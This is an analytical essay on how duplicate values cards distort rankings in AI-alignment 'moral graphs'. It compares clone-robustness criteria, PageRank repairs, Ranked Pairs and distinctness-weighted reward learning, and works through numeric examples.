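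The choice matters because a model trained on the graph would follow the attentional policies on the surviving card. The wording may also affect whether the value wins, so the same people with the same opinions could produce different winners depending on who was interviewed first. For example, participants might think people outgrow the parenting card about a firm hand but not the one about a steady hand. If the deduplicator merges them and the "firm" card came first, participants will judge stories about firmness, and the value will probably be superseded. If the "steady" card came first, the value may end up at the top.

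First come, first served does have advantages. It's simple, it lets the participant see a card at once, and it keeps the organisers from picking the wording they like. The choice will rarely matter when two cards have almost identical wording.

Tideman's independence of clones criterion doesn't specify which member of a clone set should win. Laffond, Lainé and Laslier (1996), in *Composition-consistent tournament solutions and social choice functions*, proposed a requirement that does, called *composition consistency*. They seem not to have known of Tideman's criterion, and for decades researchers treated the two ideas as loosely related. Berker, Casacuberta and colleagues (2025), in *From Independence of Clones to Composition Consistency*, worked out the relationship between them.

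### The best member of the best group

Berker and colleagues use an election with twelve voters:

| Voters | First | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | a₁ | a₂ | b | c |
| 2 | a₂ | a₁ | b | c |
| 4 | b | c | a₂ | a₁ |
| 3 | c | a₂ | a₁ | b |

No voter ranks b or c between a₁ and a₂, so those two are clones. Instant-runoff voting first eliminates a₂, which has two first places, and its ballots pass to a₁. It then eliminates c, which has three first places. Those voters' next choice, a₂, has already been eliminated, so their ballots also pass to a₁, and a₁ beats b by 8 to 4.

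This satisfies Tideman's criterion, because one of the clones wins with or without the other. But nine of the twelve voters prefer a₂ to a₁. Seven of those nine rank b or c first, so their ballots don't count for a₂ when the choice between the clones is made. That choice is in effect left to the five voters who rank a clone first, and they prefer a₁ by 3 to 2.

Composition consistency rules this out by comparing two ways of counting. One way is to apply the rule to the ballots as they are. The other has two stages. It first replaces each clone set by a single entry and applies the rule to find the winning group, then applies the same rule to the members of that group alone. A rule f is composition-consistent if both ways always give the same winners:

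f(σ) = ⋃ f(σ|K), over all groups K that win the first stage.

Here σ stands for the full ballots and σ|K for the ballots with all candidates outside K removed. A candidate with no clones counts as a group of one. For the twelve voters, the first stage elects the group {a₁, a₂} and the second elects a₂ by 9 to 3. Instant-runoff voting on the full ballots elects a₁, so it fails.

Any rule that satisfies composition consistency is also independent of clones. Removing one member of a clone set does not change the first stage, because the set still has one entry in the same place on every ballot. The same groups therefore win. The example with twelve voters shows that the converse is false, so composition consistency is strictly stronger than independence of clones.

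Berker and colleagues then checked rules known to be independent of clones, and most of them failed. Schulze's rule and Holliday and Pacuit's Split Cycle failed along with instant-runoff voting, though less severely. In an election with 15 voters, these two rules produce a tie between clones b and c, although b beats c by 8 to 7. That narrow majority is the weakest link in a cycle that runs through the other two candidates. Split Cycle discards the weakest link of every cycle, so the majority between the clones doesn't count because of candidates it doesn't involve.

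A variant of Ranked Pairs is composition-consistent. Ranked Pairs accepts head-to-head majorities from the largest to the smallest and skips any that would complete a cycle. When majorities are equal in size, the variant uses one fixed voter's ballot to order them. Zavist and Tideman proposed this tie-break to make the rule independent of clones, and Berker and colleagues later proved that it also ensures composition consistency. However, it gives one voter more say than the others. If the rule instead selects every option that wins under some voter's tie-break, it treats all voters equally and remains independent of clones, but it is no longer composition-consistent.

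Berker and colleagues also give a general way to make any neutral rule, meaning one that doesn't depend on the candidates' names, composition-consistent. Clone sets can sit inside larger clone sets, so the method arranges them in a tree. It applies the rule to the largest groups, then to the groups inside the winning one, and continues until it reaches individual candidates. With this change, instant-runoff voting elects a₂. The modified rule still treats voters equally if the original did, and it gives the same result whenever there are no clones.

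Under the modified rules, one voter can change the result by moving a non-clone between two clones, the same weakness that led Tideman to reject screening for clones. Ranking a winner higher may also make it lose, even if this never happens under the original rule. Berker and colleagues can rule this out only for changes that leave every clone set intact.

### Why full rankings are harder

For rules that output a full ranking rather than only winners, composition consistency means that clones must appear next to each other, in the order the rule would give them if it ranked them alone. Berker and colleagues proved that no such rule can meet this requirement if it treats all voters equally.

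An election with two voters gives a sense of the difficulty. One ranks the candidates a, b, c and the other ranks them c, b, a. Any two candidates are tied, so a rule that treats voters and candidates equally has to accept both orders of any pair. Both {a, b} and {b, c} are clone sets. If we group a with b, the rule must return these four rankings:

abc, bac, cab, cba.

If we group b with c, it must return these:

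abc, acb, bca, cba.

The lists differ, and a rule can return only one of them. Letting one voter break ties would remove the problem, but voters would no longer be treated equally. According to Berker and colleagues, an odd number of voters would also remove it, because no two candidates can then tie head to head.

The theorem assumes complete ballots, so it doesn't strictly apply to a moral graph. But one of the two training schemes that Klingefjord and colleagues sketch uses the whole ranking, and an odd number of participants wouldn't prevent ties there. Most pairs of values have no judgements, so they stay tied however many people take part. In the seven-value example, five of the values have the same score.

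### Choosing the canonical card

Berker and colleagues point out that clones are especially easy to introduce when people vote on drafts of a text, such as an organisation's guiding principles. Values cards are texts of this kind. Suppose a₁ and a₂ are two wordings of one value and a₁ arrived first. The published method then makes a₁ the canonical card, and nobody is asked to compare it with a₂. Instant-runoff ballots at least record that nine of twelve people prefer a₂, even though the voting rule doesn't use this information well.

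Participants can accept one wording of their value and still prefer another. Klingefjord and colleagues can defend the match by pointing out that 95% of participants felt well represented by the card they ended up with, but all twelve voters might agree that a₁ describes their value well even though nine of them would choose a₂ if they could.

Under the paper's test, two cards match if the people who articulated them would agree to update both to the same list. This suggests that revising the cards jointly, perhaps with an item from each, would be better, but the procedure has no step for revising the older card.

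A method closer to composition consistency would keep every wording, rank the values as groups, and let participants pick the wording within each group. By the earlier estimate, the system matched about 400 participants to an existing card. It could show each of them their own card and the existing one, and ask which better describes what they care about. This would add one question to a 15-minute process and produce about 400 comparisons, an average of fewer than five for each of the 85 values, though popular values would get more. The question would have to differ from the one about wisdom, since two wordings of the same value may be equally wise.

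A developer could also keep more than one wording in use. *Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice* (2015) considers rules that choose the winner by lottery. In its example, *a* and *b* each have a probability of 1/2 until *b′*, a clone of *b*, is added. Tideman's criterion requires only that *a* keep its 1/2. Composition consistency also fixes how *b* and *b′* share the other 1/2. If a contest between just those two would give *b* 2/3 and *b′* 1/3, their probabilities when *a* is included must be 1/3 and 1/6. A model could likewise learn from both wordings of a value in proportion to their support, without giving the value extra weight for having two wordings.

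Either approach has the problem that participants judge stories, and each story describes one particular card. If a₂ replaces a₁ after the judging, its edges come from answers about a₁'s wording. This is harmless if participants would have judged both wordings the same way. If they wouldn't have, as with the firm and the steady hand, then a₁ and a₂ were not clones, and a₂ needs its own judgements.

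## Whether a ranking of values should ignore duplicates

Giving a value two cards instead of one can change PageRank's winner. This is a fault only if duplicates should make no difference. In an election, it seems obvious that they shouldn't, since few people would say that Tideman deserved to become treasurer because he had nominated Michelle's best friend. It is less obvious for values, because if a value keeps turning up in different words, that might seem to be a reason to rank it higher.

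The argument for ignoring duplicates has two premises:

1. The ranking should depend only on which values people judge wiser than which others in a given context.
2. A second card for a value already in the graph adds no judgement of this kind.

A duplicate here means a second card for the same value, whether or not the two cards have the same edges. If both premises are true, adding a duplicate should not change the ranking, because nothing that determines the ranking has changed. Anyone who wants duplicates to count has to reject one of the premises.

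### What the ranking is for

The first premise nearly restates the purpose of a moral graph, which is to record judgements of wisdom rather than popularity. Klingefjord and colleagues draw on Charles Taylor, who, in their account, sees moral learning as a series of local steps, each justified by what the person gains from it rather than by an ultimate principle. On this view, a participant who agrees that someone became wiser by moving from B to A is making a claim about B and A that doesn't depend on how many ways there are to describe B.

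PageRank fits this premise poorly even when there are no duplicates. In the seven-value example, it ranks A above X, although nobody compared them. About 4% of the time, Klingefjord and colleagues could not resolve a conflict between two values, and they left it out of the graph so that a model could use its own discretion. But PageRank still orders any two values whose scores differ.

A defender of PageRank could weaken the premise to let the ranking also depend on what one can reasonably infer from people's judgements. It might then count in A's favour that A supersedes three values and X only two. The argument still works, because a duplicate gives no new grounds for inference. If three wordings of E lead to X, one can infer no more about X than from a single wording.

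### New answers to an old question

The second premise is true of the card itself, but a new card also leads to new stories, and participants' answers to those stories are new information. Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025), in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, allow for this in a related setting, where an algorithm learns to score a model's answers from people's choices between pairs of them. They want the scores to stay almost the same when somebody adds a near-copy of an existing answer, since a near-copy reveals little more about what people prefer. But they require this only if the dataset is *representative*, meaning each answer beats each other answer as often in the data as it would in the whole population. Otherwise a larger dataset has some value, and the scores may reasonably change.

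The 2023 moral graph had about fifteen judgements per edge, so it was probably far from representative. Suppose only 40% of the population would agree that moving from B to A is a gain in wisdom. A sample of fifteen people will produce a majority in favour about 21% of the time. If a second card for A brings in fifteen more answers, pooling all thirty lowers the chance of a mistaken majority to about 10%.

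The second card also gets its own story. If participants accept the move in one story and reject it in the other, the storytelling probably influenced at least one of the results, which nobody would notice with only one card and one story.

These are real benefits, but the organisers could get them without a duplicate, by collecting more answers or writing a second story about the original card. They also depend on somebody pooling the answers, because PageRank treats the two cards as different values. The second premise therefore needs a small correction to say that a duplicate adds no judgement about a new pair of values. The extra answers may change the ranking, but only as much as the same answers about the original card would have.

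### People or descriptions

If many people independently arrive at the same value, that is some evidence that it matters. About thirteen of the participants who had had or considered an abortion arrived at "Informed Autonomy". It would be odd to give it no more weight than a value that only one of them mentioned.

However, the evidence comes from the same thirteen people whether the deduplicator gives them one card or four. Suppose sixty people hold one value and share one card, while ten people hold another value and have three cards because the deduplicator missed two matches. A ranking that rewards extra cards would favour the value with ten supporters. Anyone who believes that repetition is evidence should find this especially objectionable, and should want the ranking to count people directly.

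PageRank counts descriptions through the base score, which every card receives whether one person articulated it or sixty did. But the 2023 run also collected data on people. Participants saw six values and picked those they thought wise to apply to the question they had chosen. Klingefjord and colleagues have their own reason to keep track of people, since they want each value to belong to an identifiable group so that anyone can check who shares it. If thirteen people are spread over four cards, they look like four small groups.

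How much the number of supporters should matter is a separate question. A large number is evidence that many people care about a value, which is different from evidence that the value is wise. Even that evidence is weaker if the articulations are not independent. Ten people who agree on their wording beforehand provide something closer to one articulation than ten, and because GPT-4 writes every card, a recurring phrase may come from the model. Somebody could still revise the first premise so that the ranking depends on the number of people as well as on their judgements, but there would be no reason to count duplicates, since an extra card does not add any people.

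### Real distinctions

Sometimes a card that looks like a duplicate adds a useful distinction. Splitting a graph's single honesty card into "Epistemic Humility", "Honest Exchange" and "Embodied Authenticity" would be an improvement, and the ranking should be allowed to change as a result. Participants might judge only one of the three to be wiser than some other value.

But these are three different values, so judgements about them are new and the second premise doesn't apply. People who disagree about such a case disagree about whether the cards describe the same value, but they can still agree that true duplicates should not count.

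This answer is harder to exploit than it may seem. Anyone who benefits from an extra card could call it a distinction, but they would have to name something that one card directs attention to and the other does not, and a situation in which the difference would change a model's advice. That would be fairly hard to do for two cards that differ by an adjective.

Tideman's criterion of independence of clones is also a problem when the values are really distinct. B, C and D are clones in the graph sense even if they stand for patience, honesty and courage, so the criterion would not allow the winner to change when somebody adds or removes courage. The argument above gives no reason for this restriction. Courage is a different value from patience, and participants who judged A wiser than courage added something to what the graph records.

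Tideman reasonably defined clones by how people vote, because votes are the only information a voting rule receives. A moral graph also contains the text of the cards, which anyone can read to look for duplicates. Requiring the ranking to ignore duplicates therefore makes more sense than requiring it to ignore every set of values with matching edges.

### Whether voting criteria apply

Klingefjord and colleagues write that they do not want "an aggregative social choice mechanism". They compare their method to Wikipedia and Stack Overflow, where a large group works on a shared structure and eventually approves of it. This comparison might suggest that a criterion for voting rules doesn't apply to a moral graph, since duplicate Wikipedia articles, though a nuisance, don't make other articles less prominent.

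The comparison fits the graph better than the ranking. PageRank adds up scores, and Klingefjord and colleagues describe it as letting "transitive votes" build on each other. A method that adds up votes can count the same support twice or divide it among copies, whether or not anyone calls it aggregative.

The argument for ignoring duplicates does not depend on voting either. A historian who finds three copies of the same chronicle still has only one source. Duplicates become a problem when an algorithm turns the graph into a ranking and a developer trains a model on the result. If people only browsed the graph, for example to see what others had found wiser than their own value, duplicates would just be clutter, and the Wikipedia comparison would be a good answer.

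### Comprehensive values

In Ruth Chang's terms, a value that balances several others is more comprehensive than they are. If A supersedes three values and X supersedes two, A might cover more of what matters, and a higher score would then be appropriate.

In *All Things Considered*, Chang (2004) starts from a puzzle about judgements in which different considerations favour different options. Somebody may find one career more exciting and another more secure, and still judge the first better all things considered. Chang proposes that "all things considered" stands for a more comprehensive value, often without a name. In the career example, this value has excitement and security as parts and determines how much each counts. One value is part of another if having the first helps constitute having the second, as originality and clarity help constitute philosophical talent.

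Chang's *Putting Together Morality and Well-Being* describes a committee that has to fill a chair in philosophy. One candidate, Aye, is quite original but has no feel for history, while the other, Bea, is unoriginal but has slightly more historical sensitivity. Chang thinks the committee should clearly choose Aye, because she has more philosophical talent. If the committee's form listed originality once and historical sensitivity three times in different words, Bea would win on three lines and Aye on one, but Bea would be no more talented than before. Likewise, a value that supersedes three wordings of patience is no more comprehensive than one that supersedes patience once.

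Chang comes close to this point in a note about conflicts in which the same value is at stake on both sides, for example because the world allows only one of two instances of it. She writes that the more comprehensive value is then identical with the value at stake, which means that two instances of one value do not combine into a broader one.

Her account also gives little support to counting superseded values that really are distinct. She argues that a comprehensive value is more than a collection of parts, and compares it to the picture on a jigsaw puzzle, which determines where the pieces go. To show what happens without a picture, she imagines a room containing a corkscrew, a quadratic equation and a plate of sea urchin sushi. Someone has to say which is best, considering the corkscrew's usefulness, the equation's beauty and the sushi's taste. They could declare the equation's beauty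 ten times as important as the other two qualities, but that would only be an invented weighting, which she calls a "Frankenstein" value.

PageRank's weighting has a similar weakness because, in the seven-value example, it gives each superseded value the same weight, although two important values could easily matter more than three minor ones. Chang also doesn't claim that a single comprehensive value resolves every conflict. If A balances B, C and D while X balances E and F, comparing A with X would require a further value that has both of them as parts, and counting edges does not identify that value.

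Chang argues that her view should be taken seriously but doesn't claim to have proved it, and she admits that she cannot explain what holds a comprehensive value together. This defence of the count depends on her view. Even if her view is right, the number of distinct superseded values is at best a rough sign of comprehensiveness, and duplicates make it less reliable.

### What richer information can do

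Klingefjord and colleagues suggest that a moral graph might escape Arrow's impossibility theorem and similar impasses because it records how values relate to each other and to contexts, but they don't work the idea out. They cite the economist Amartya Sen, who took the theorem as a reason to base social choices on broader information. Sen later made a similar case for democracy in general in an article on the World Economic Forum's site (2014), where he also recommended more interactive public reasoning. If richer information can avoid Arrow's result, perhaps it can also remove the effects of duplicates.

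Sen (1999), in his Nobel lecture *The Possibility of Social Choice*, explains that Arrow's result still holds if we know how strongly each person prefers one option to another but cannot compare those strengths between people. It no longer holds if we can compare how well off different people are, even if we can only say who is better off and not by how much. Roberts (2006), in *Social Choice Theory and the Informational Basis Approach*, is less optimistic about relying on such comparisons. He argues that even with much richer ones, workable rules must ignore a range of questions about distribution. A moral graph doesn't record how well off people are, so Sen's result does not carry over to it directly.

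Clone effects come from how a voting rule uses its information. Instant-runoff voting and Ranked Pairs are independent of clones and the Borda count is not, although all three use only rankings. More information therefore helps only if the rule uses it well.

Comparable measures of well-being can help in this way. Take the five-voter election in which adding b′, a clone of b, caused option a to lose under the Borda count. Suppose the three voters who prefer a would get 10 units of well-being from a, 5 from b and 4 from b′, and the other two would get 10 from b, 9 from b′ and 4 from a. The totals are 38 for a, 35 for b and 30 for b′. Option a wins whether or not b′ is present, because each option's total depends only on the well-being that option provides.

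The text of the cards in a moral graph contains the information needed to find duplicates, but PageRank uses only the edges. Sen discusses a restriction of this kind, called *neutrality*, under which a rule depends on the votes for and against each option but not on what the options are. He calls neutrality "a somewhat flattering name" for a limit on information. He was concerned that a neutral rule cannot take account of, say, the income inequality that an option would bring. Similarly, a neutral ranking of a moral graph cannot take account of two cards listing the same attentional policies. Sen's argument is therefore a reason to use the cards' text, which makes it easier to ignore duplicates.

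### A requirement for moral graphs

A defensible requirement would be narrower than Tideman's criterion in covering only duplicates, and broader in protecting the whole ranking as well as the winner. It can start from a record of every judgement: who made it, in which context, about which two cards, and with what answer. Replace each card in the record by the value it describes. If the same person gave the same answer about two wordings of one value, count that answer once. The requirement is then:

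*If two records become identical after this replacement, they must produce the same ranking of values.*

Under this rule, A keeps its place in the ranking when it has two cards, and three versions of E give X no more support than one. New answers about a duplicate still count as further answers about the same value. Patience, honesty and courage remain three separate values even if their edges match. Anyone who wants to consider how many people hold a value can add that number to the record.

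The requirement assumes that somebody can tell which cards describe the same value, but for some pairs nobody can be sure. Sen's treatment of rough comparisons suggests a way to handle these pairs. He points out that we can be confident Nero gained less from the burning of Rome than all the other Romans together lost, without measuring either exactly. The organisers could similarly calculate the ranking twice, once with a doubtful pair merged and once with it kept separate, and treat only what the two rankings share as settled.

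Procaccia and colleagues offer a more gradual standard. They represent each answer as a point in space, so that similar answers lie close together. For every tolerance δ > 0 there must be a distance ε > 0 such that, if somebody adds an answer x′ within ε of an existing answer x, then

|new score(y) − old score(y)| ≤ δ for every existing answer y,

and the scores of x and x′ also differ by at most δ. Two existing answers can then change places only if their scores were within 2δ of each other. A moral graph that met this standard would avoid the sudden reversals that led Tideman to reject screening for clones.

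This standard would be hard to apply to the published method for two reasons. First, Procaccia and colleagues assume that nobody values two nearby answers very differently, and the cards about a firm hand and a steady hand might break that assumption. Second, the distance between cards would have to reflect what people respond to, not only the wording.

The other difficulty is that an edge either exists or doesn't, so a single answer can change a value's score by 0.85b or more, no matter how similar two cards are. To meet the gradual standard, a ranking would need to account for how strongly participants support each edge.

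## Ranking rules that resist duplicates

Any deduplicator will miss some matches, so it matters how the ranking responds to the duplicates that remain. Voting theorists, network researchers and people who train language models have worked on this problem. Their methods give different results for the seven-value example, in which A supersedes B, C and D, X supersedes E and F, and nobody has compared A with X.

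### Ranked Pairs and Schulze's rule

Instant-runoff voting is independent of clones, but it needs complete rankings, which a moral graph doesn't have. Ranked Pairs and Schulze's rule need only the margin between each pair of options. In a moral graph, the margin of an edge could be the number of participants who called the move a gain in wisdom minus the number who said it wasn't.

These rules were designed to handle cycles. Suppose participants judge Q wiser than P by a margin of 9, R wiser than Q by 7, and P wiser than R by 3. Klingefjord and colleagues would ignore all three edges and leave the values unranked. Ranked Pairs discards only the weakest edge. It goes through the edges from the largest margin to the smallest, accepting Q over P and R over Q, then rejecting P over R because it would complete a cycle. The resulting order is R, Q, P, and R wins because no accepted edge places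 it below another value.

Schulze's rule compares chains of victories, where a chain's strength is its smallest margin. R beats Q by 7 and Q beats P by 9, so the chain from R to P has a strength of 7. The only chain from P to R is P's direct victory, with a strength of 3, so R ranks above P. The rule compares every pair this way, using the strongest chain in each direction, and elects an option that no other option outranks. Here it also gives the order R, Q, P. The two rules always agree when there are three options, as Delemazure notes, but they can differ when there are more.

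When two pairs have equal margins, the result of Ranked Pairs can depend on which comes first. Berker and colleagues point out that finding every option that wins under some ordering of the tied pairs is NP-hard, so it could be slow in a large graph. The version that breaks ties by one voter's ballot is fast, but no participant in a moral graph supplies a full ballot. With about fifteen judgements per edge, equal margins must be common, but they affect the result only where there are cycles, and the 2023 graph had one.

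The seven-value graph has no cycles, so both rules accept all five edges. No edge ranks another value above A or X, so the two tie for first place. They still tie if E has three versions. If A has two versions, both versions tie with X.

PageRank separates A from X only by counting the values that each supersedes, and duplicates distort that count. A tie reflects what participants said more accurately. A developer who wanted to break it could ask people to compare the unbeaten values directly. Ten unbeaten values in one context form 45 pairs. At fifteen judgements per pair, comparing them all would take 225 participants reading three stories each. If those participants saw only a shift in focus between A and X, the tie would stand, and the model could use its own discretion, as Klingefjord and colleagues already allow for conflicts they couldn't resolve.

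Ratings based on game theory lead to the same tie. In one such game, two players each name a value. A player gains a point if participants judged their value wiser than the opponent's, loses one if participants judged it less wise, and gets nothing if nobody compared the two. The only safe choices are A, X or a random mixture of them, because every other value can lose. A mixture that no opponent can expect to beat is called a *maximal lottery*. *Deviation Ratings* (Marris, Liu and colleagues, 2025) counts maximal lotteries among several methods that ignore exact copies but work only when two players have strictly opposed interests.

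Marris and colleagues extend the property to games with any number of players. They had Chatbot Arena in mind, a leaderboard where people compare language models on prompts that anyone can submit. Someone could raise a model's score by submitting many similar prompts that suit it. The *deviation rating* of an option is the amount a player would expect to gain by switching to it from the most stable equilibrium of the game. In the seven-value game, A and X get a rating of 0 and the other five values get −1/2. Adding a second version of A or two more versions of E would not change these ratings.

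These rules have a serious weakness in a sparse graph, because a value with no edges is also unbeaten. Suppose a second version of B arrives late and collects too few judgements for any edge. It ties for first place with A and X, although participants have agreed that A is wiser than B. The organisers could exclude this card by requiring a winner to have at least one incoming edge. But if the duplicated value is in the middle of a chain, one version might have an edge from the value below it but none to the value above it, and would still tie for first. Independence of clones covers only cards with the same edges, and real duplicates often have different ones.

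If there is no cycle, an edge with a vote of 8 to 7 has the same effect as one with a vote of 15 to 0, so a single answer can still decide whether a value is unbeaten.

### Repairing PageRank

It is possible to keep PageRank and change how it treats duplicates. Was and Skibski (2020), in *Axiomatic Characterization of PageRank*, use a more general formula than the one for the moral graph:

score(v) = w(v) + d × Σ score(u)/k(u)

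A starting weight, w(v), replaces the equal base score and can differ between nodes. A search engine could use it to favour pages a user has bookmarked.

Was and Skibski prove that PageRank is the only measure that satisfies six simple conditions. One of them, *Node Redirect*, concerns copies, meaning nodes with exactly the same outgoing edges. If two copies are merged into one node that takes their combined starting weight and all their incoming edges, its score is the sum of their old scores, and no other node's score changes.

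Despite this property, the measure does badly with duplicates because the usual calculation gives every card the same starting weight, b, so a second card for a value adds another b. Setting each card's starting weight to the number of people who articulated it fixes this. If the deduplicator misses a match, the same people are split across two cards, and the total starting weight stays the same.

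Suppose ten people articulated each of the seven values, and let b be the weight of ten people. With one card per value, A scores 3.55b and X scores 2.7b, as before. Now split E's ten people over three cards, each with a weight of b/3 and an edge to X:

score(X) = b(1 + 0.85 × (1/3 + 1/3 + 1/3 + 1)) = 2.7b

X no longer gains from the extra versions of E, even if nobody notices that they describe the same value. Under plain PageRank, X rose to 4.4b and won.

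Starting weights aren't enough when the duplicates are at the top. If A's people are split evenly over two cards, each card starts with b/2 and scores

b(0.5 + 0.85 × 3/2) = 1.775b.

Both cards rank below X. Their scores add up to 3.55b, the same as A scored with one card, so A wins if the program adds up scores within each group of duplicates. But somebody first has to decide that the two cards are duplicates.

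An edge from A₁ to A₂ would make the group's total wrong, because A₂ would score 3.28b and the group 5.06b. Node Redirect wouldn't apply here because A₁ would have an outgoing edge that A₂ lacks. The program therefore has to drop edges between duplicates.

One more correction is necessary when a card leads to several values. In the earlier example with P, Q and R, five cards led to both P and Q. Duplicating P lowered Q from 3.125b to 2.42b, because each of these cards then divided its score among three edges instead of two. Node Redirect doesn't prevent this. It keeps both edges when it merges the copies of P, so two thirds of each shared card's contribution still goes to P. To return Q to 3.125b, the program has to treat the edges to the two copies as one edge and split that edge's share equally between the copies.

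| Change to PageRank | Problem it solves | Needs a judgement of sameness? |
|---|---|---|
| Starting weight equal to the number of people | Copies of a superseded value raise the value above it | No |
| Adding up scores within a group | Copies of a leading value split its score | Yes |
| Dropping edges between duplicates | Copies raise each other's scores | Yes |
| Treating edges to several copies as one | Copies take score away from other values | Yes |

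With all four changes, a group of duplicates gets the same score as a single merged card, provided its members have the same outgoing edges. If they don't, the organisers should pool the answers about them first. Without pooling, if only one of two versions of E collected enough judgements for an edge to X, X's score would fall to 2.275b.

Merging the cards would give the same result, but a grouping is easier to undo.

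The starting weights also make some mistaken mergers harmless. Suppose the deduplicator merges B and C even though one is about patience and the other about honesty. Under plain PageRank, the merger lowers A's score from 3.55b to 2.7b. With weights by people, the merged card starts with 2b and passes on twice as much as B or C did alone, so A stays at 3.55b. If superseded values have the same edges, merging too many or too few of them no longer changes the scores of the values above them.

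The price is that popularity now counts. A leads X because thirty people hold the values it supersedes and twenty hold those that X supersedes. This is fairly close to the institute's original thought experiment, in which Alice's support passed through Betty to Carla. But it can also place a common value above a wiser one. Suppose sixty people articulated Y, five articulated W, and participants agree that W is wiser. If these two values have no other edges, Y scores 60 and W scores

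5 + 0.85 × 60 = 56.

Y ranks above W whenever fewer than 15% as many people articulated W as articulated Y. This is a serious failure, because Klingefjord and colleagues hope to find rare values that most people recognise as wiser once they see them. Plain PageRank has the same fault, but only when the superseded value scores above about 6.7b.

This happens because an outgoing edge does not lower a node's score. Was and Skibski illustrate this with attempts to find the best tennis player in history by PageRank, in which each match is an edge from the loser to the winner. If the top player's defeats were multiplied by 1,000, every score would stay the same, so a player who lost more than anyone else would still rank first. The organisers of a moral graph could avoid the problem by excluding superseded values and using the scores only to order the rest. In effect, this uses Ranked Pairs to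 find the unbeaten values and the repaired PageRank to break the tie between them.

Alternatively, they could give every value the same total weight and divide it among the value's versions. Popularity would then have no effect, but even the starting weights would depend on someone judging which versions express the same value.

### Reward learning and the Borda count

Procaccia and colleagues replace the judgement of sameness with a measure of distance. They designed their method for the usual way of training language models on human comparisons, in which a program learns a score, or *reward*, for each answer. The standard model assumes that a person chooses answer x over answer y with probability

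e^r(x) / (e^r(x) + e^r(y)),

where r(x) is the reward of x. The program looks for the rewards that fit the recorded choices best, with a small penalty on large rewards.

Building on earlier work, Procaccia and colleagues show that the fitted rewards rank answers by average win rate, which is the share of comparisons an answer wins, averaged over all the answers in the data. This ranking is essentially the Borda count, which rewards teaming.

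They prove that the standard method isn't robust to near-copies by constructing a population with three types of people. Type 1 makes up 40% and tends to prefer a to b and b to c. Type 2 makes up 30% and prefers c, then a, then b. The remaining 30% prefer b, then c, then a. These are the win rates, with 0.50 for an answer against itself:

| | Against a | Against b | Against c | Total | Total with a copy of c |
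|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.50 | 0.64 | 0.45 | 1.59 | 2.04 |
| b | 0.36 | 0.50 | 0.64 | 1.50 | 2.14 |
| c | 0.55 | 0.36 | 0.50 | 1.41 | 1.91 |

Answer a has the highest total until a copy of c is added. The copy adds 0.64 to b's total but only 0.45 to a's, so b overtakes a. Answer c comes last with or without the copy. Adding the copy most helps the answer that does best against c, much as the extra versions of E help X.

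The proposed remedy gives each answer a weight according to how distinct it is. The weight of an answer is the fraction of the space of possible answers that lies closer to it than to any other answer in the data. The program then minimises

−Σ w(x)w(y) p(x ≻ y) log[e^r(x) / (e^r(x) + e^r(y))] + (λ/2) Σ w(x) r(x)²,

where w(x) is the weight of x, p(x ≻ y) is the share of people who chose x over y, and λ sets the size of the penalty. Without the weights, this is the standard method.

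The fitted rewards now follow the weighted average win rate, Σ w(y) p(x ≻ y). If c and its copy split c's original weight, their combined effect on a and b does not change, so a stays ahead when the three original answers have equal weights. Procaccia and colleagues prove that the method meets their gradual standard. As a new answer moves closer to an existing one, the new answer's effect on the rewards shrinks at least as fast as the square root of the distance.

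They also tried both methods on a single request, "Describe Paris". GPT-4o-mini wrote descriptions that focused on food, art or romance, and also played the people who judged them. The simulated judges came in three types:

| Share of judges | Really like | Mildly interested in | Very uninterested in |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | Romance | Art | Food |
| 30% | Food | Romance | Art |
| 30% | Art | Food | Romance |

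One dataset had 1,000 comparisons among descriptions that focused on romance, food or art. A second dataset of the same size added descriptions focused on restaurants, which are similar to those about food. The standard method gave romance the highest average reward on the first dataset and art the highest on the second. The added descriptions help art because 70% of the judges prefer art to food, while only 40% prefer romance to food. With the weighted method, each topic's average reward hardly changed between the two datasets.

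This demonstrates the theorem more than it tests the theorem's importance. The preferences have the same structure as those in the proof, and a language model stood in for all the people. Procaccia and colleagues say it does not show how common the problem is in practice.

### Distance between values cards

The method needs a comparison of every pair of values, but participants have judged very few of the pairs in a moral graph, so applying it there requires an extra assumption. Suppose an edge gives the wiser value a win rate of 1 and the other value 0, and a pair without an edge gives both values 0.5. With one card per value, A has an average win rate of 5/7 (71%) and X has 4.5/7 (64%). Adding two more versions of E changes these averages to 67% and 72%, so X wins. If the three versions of E share the weight of one value, the averages return to 71% for A and 64% for X.

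Average win rates also avoid the vote splitting that hurts A under PageRank. A₁ and A₂ each get full credit for superseding B, C and D, instead of splitting it. Even an edge between the two versions has little effect, because it changes only the part of the average that comes from A's own weight.

| Rule | One card per value | Two versions of A | Three versions of E |
|---|---|---|---|
| PageRank | A | X | X |
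| Ranked Pairs or Schulze | A and X tie | A and X tie | A and X tie |
| Repaired PageRank | A | A | A |
| Average win rate | A | A | X |
| Average win rate, weighted by distinctness | A | A | A |

On this example, distinctness weighting does as well as the repaired PageRank without anyone having to decide which cards are the same. But it counts only direct judgements, so support no longer passes from Alice through Betty to Carla. It also treats every missing comparison as an even split, which means guessing the result for 97% of the pairs in the 2023 graph.

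An answer can lose most of its weight to a near-copy. Procaccia and colleagues give an example in which the space of answers is a square with sides of length 1 and the data contains answers at three of its corners. The answer at (1, 1) has a weight of 37.5%. After they add a near-copy at (0.9, 1), the copy gets 39.5% and the original keeps 2.5%, because the copy lies between the original and most of the square.

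Berriaud and Wattenhofer (2025), in *Clone-Robust Weights in Metric Spaces*, object to this. They wanted to weight the tasks in a benchmark so that several similar tasks don't dominate the result. They point out that two near-copies can get very different weights, and that the weights jump when a near-copy becomes an exact one. The weights also depend on where one draws the boundary of the space.

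An uneven split of weight between two near-copies does little harm to the weighted win rate, because other answers do about equally well against both. It could do more harm in a moral graph. A near-copy that took most of a card's weight and had edges to different values would also redirect most of that card's influence, and somebody could write such a card on purpose.

Berriaud and Wattenhofer instead propose drawing a ball of radius r around every card. Each point covered by at least one ball has one unit of weight, split equally among the cards whose balls cover it. A card's weight is its average share over all the covered points. If r is 1 and two cards lie at 0 and 10 on a line, each gets a weight of 50%. If a near-copy is added at 0.2, its ball overlaps almost completely with the ball around 0, so those two cards get 26% each and the card at 10 keeps 48%.

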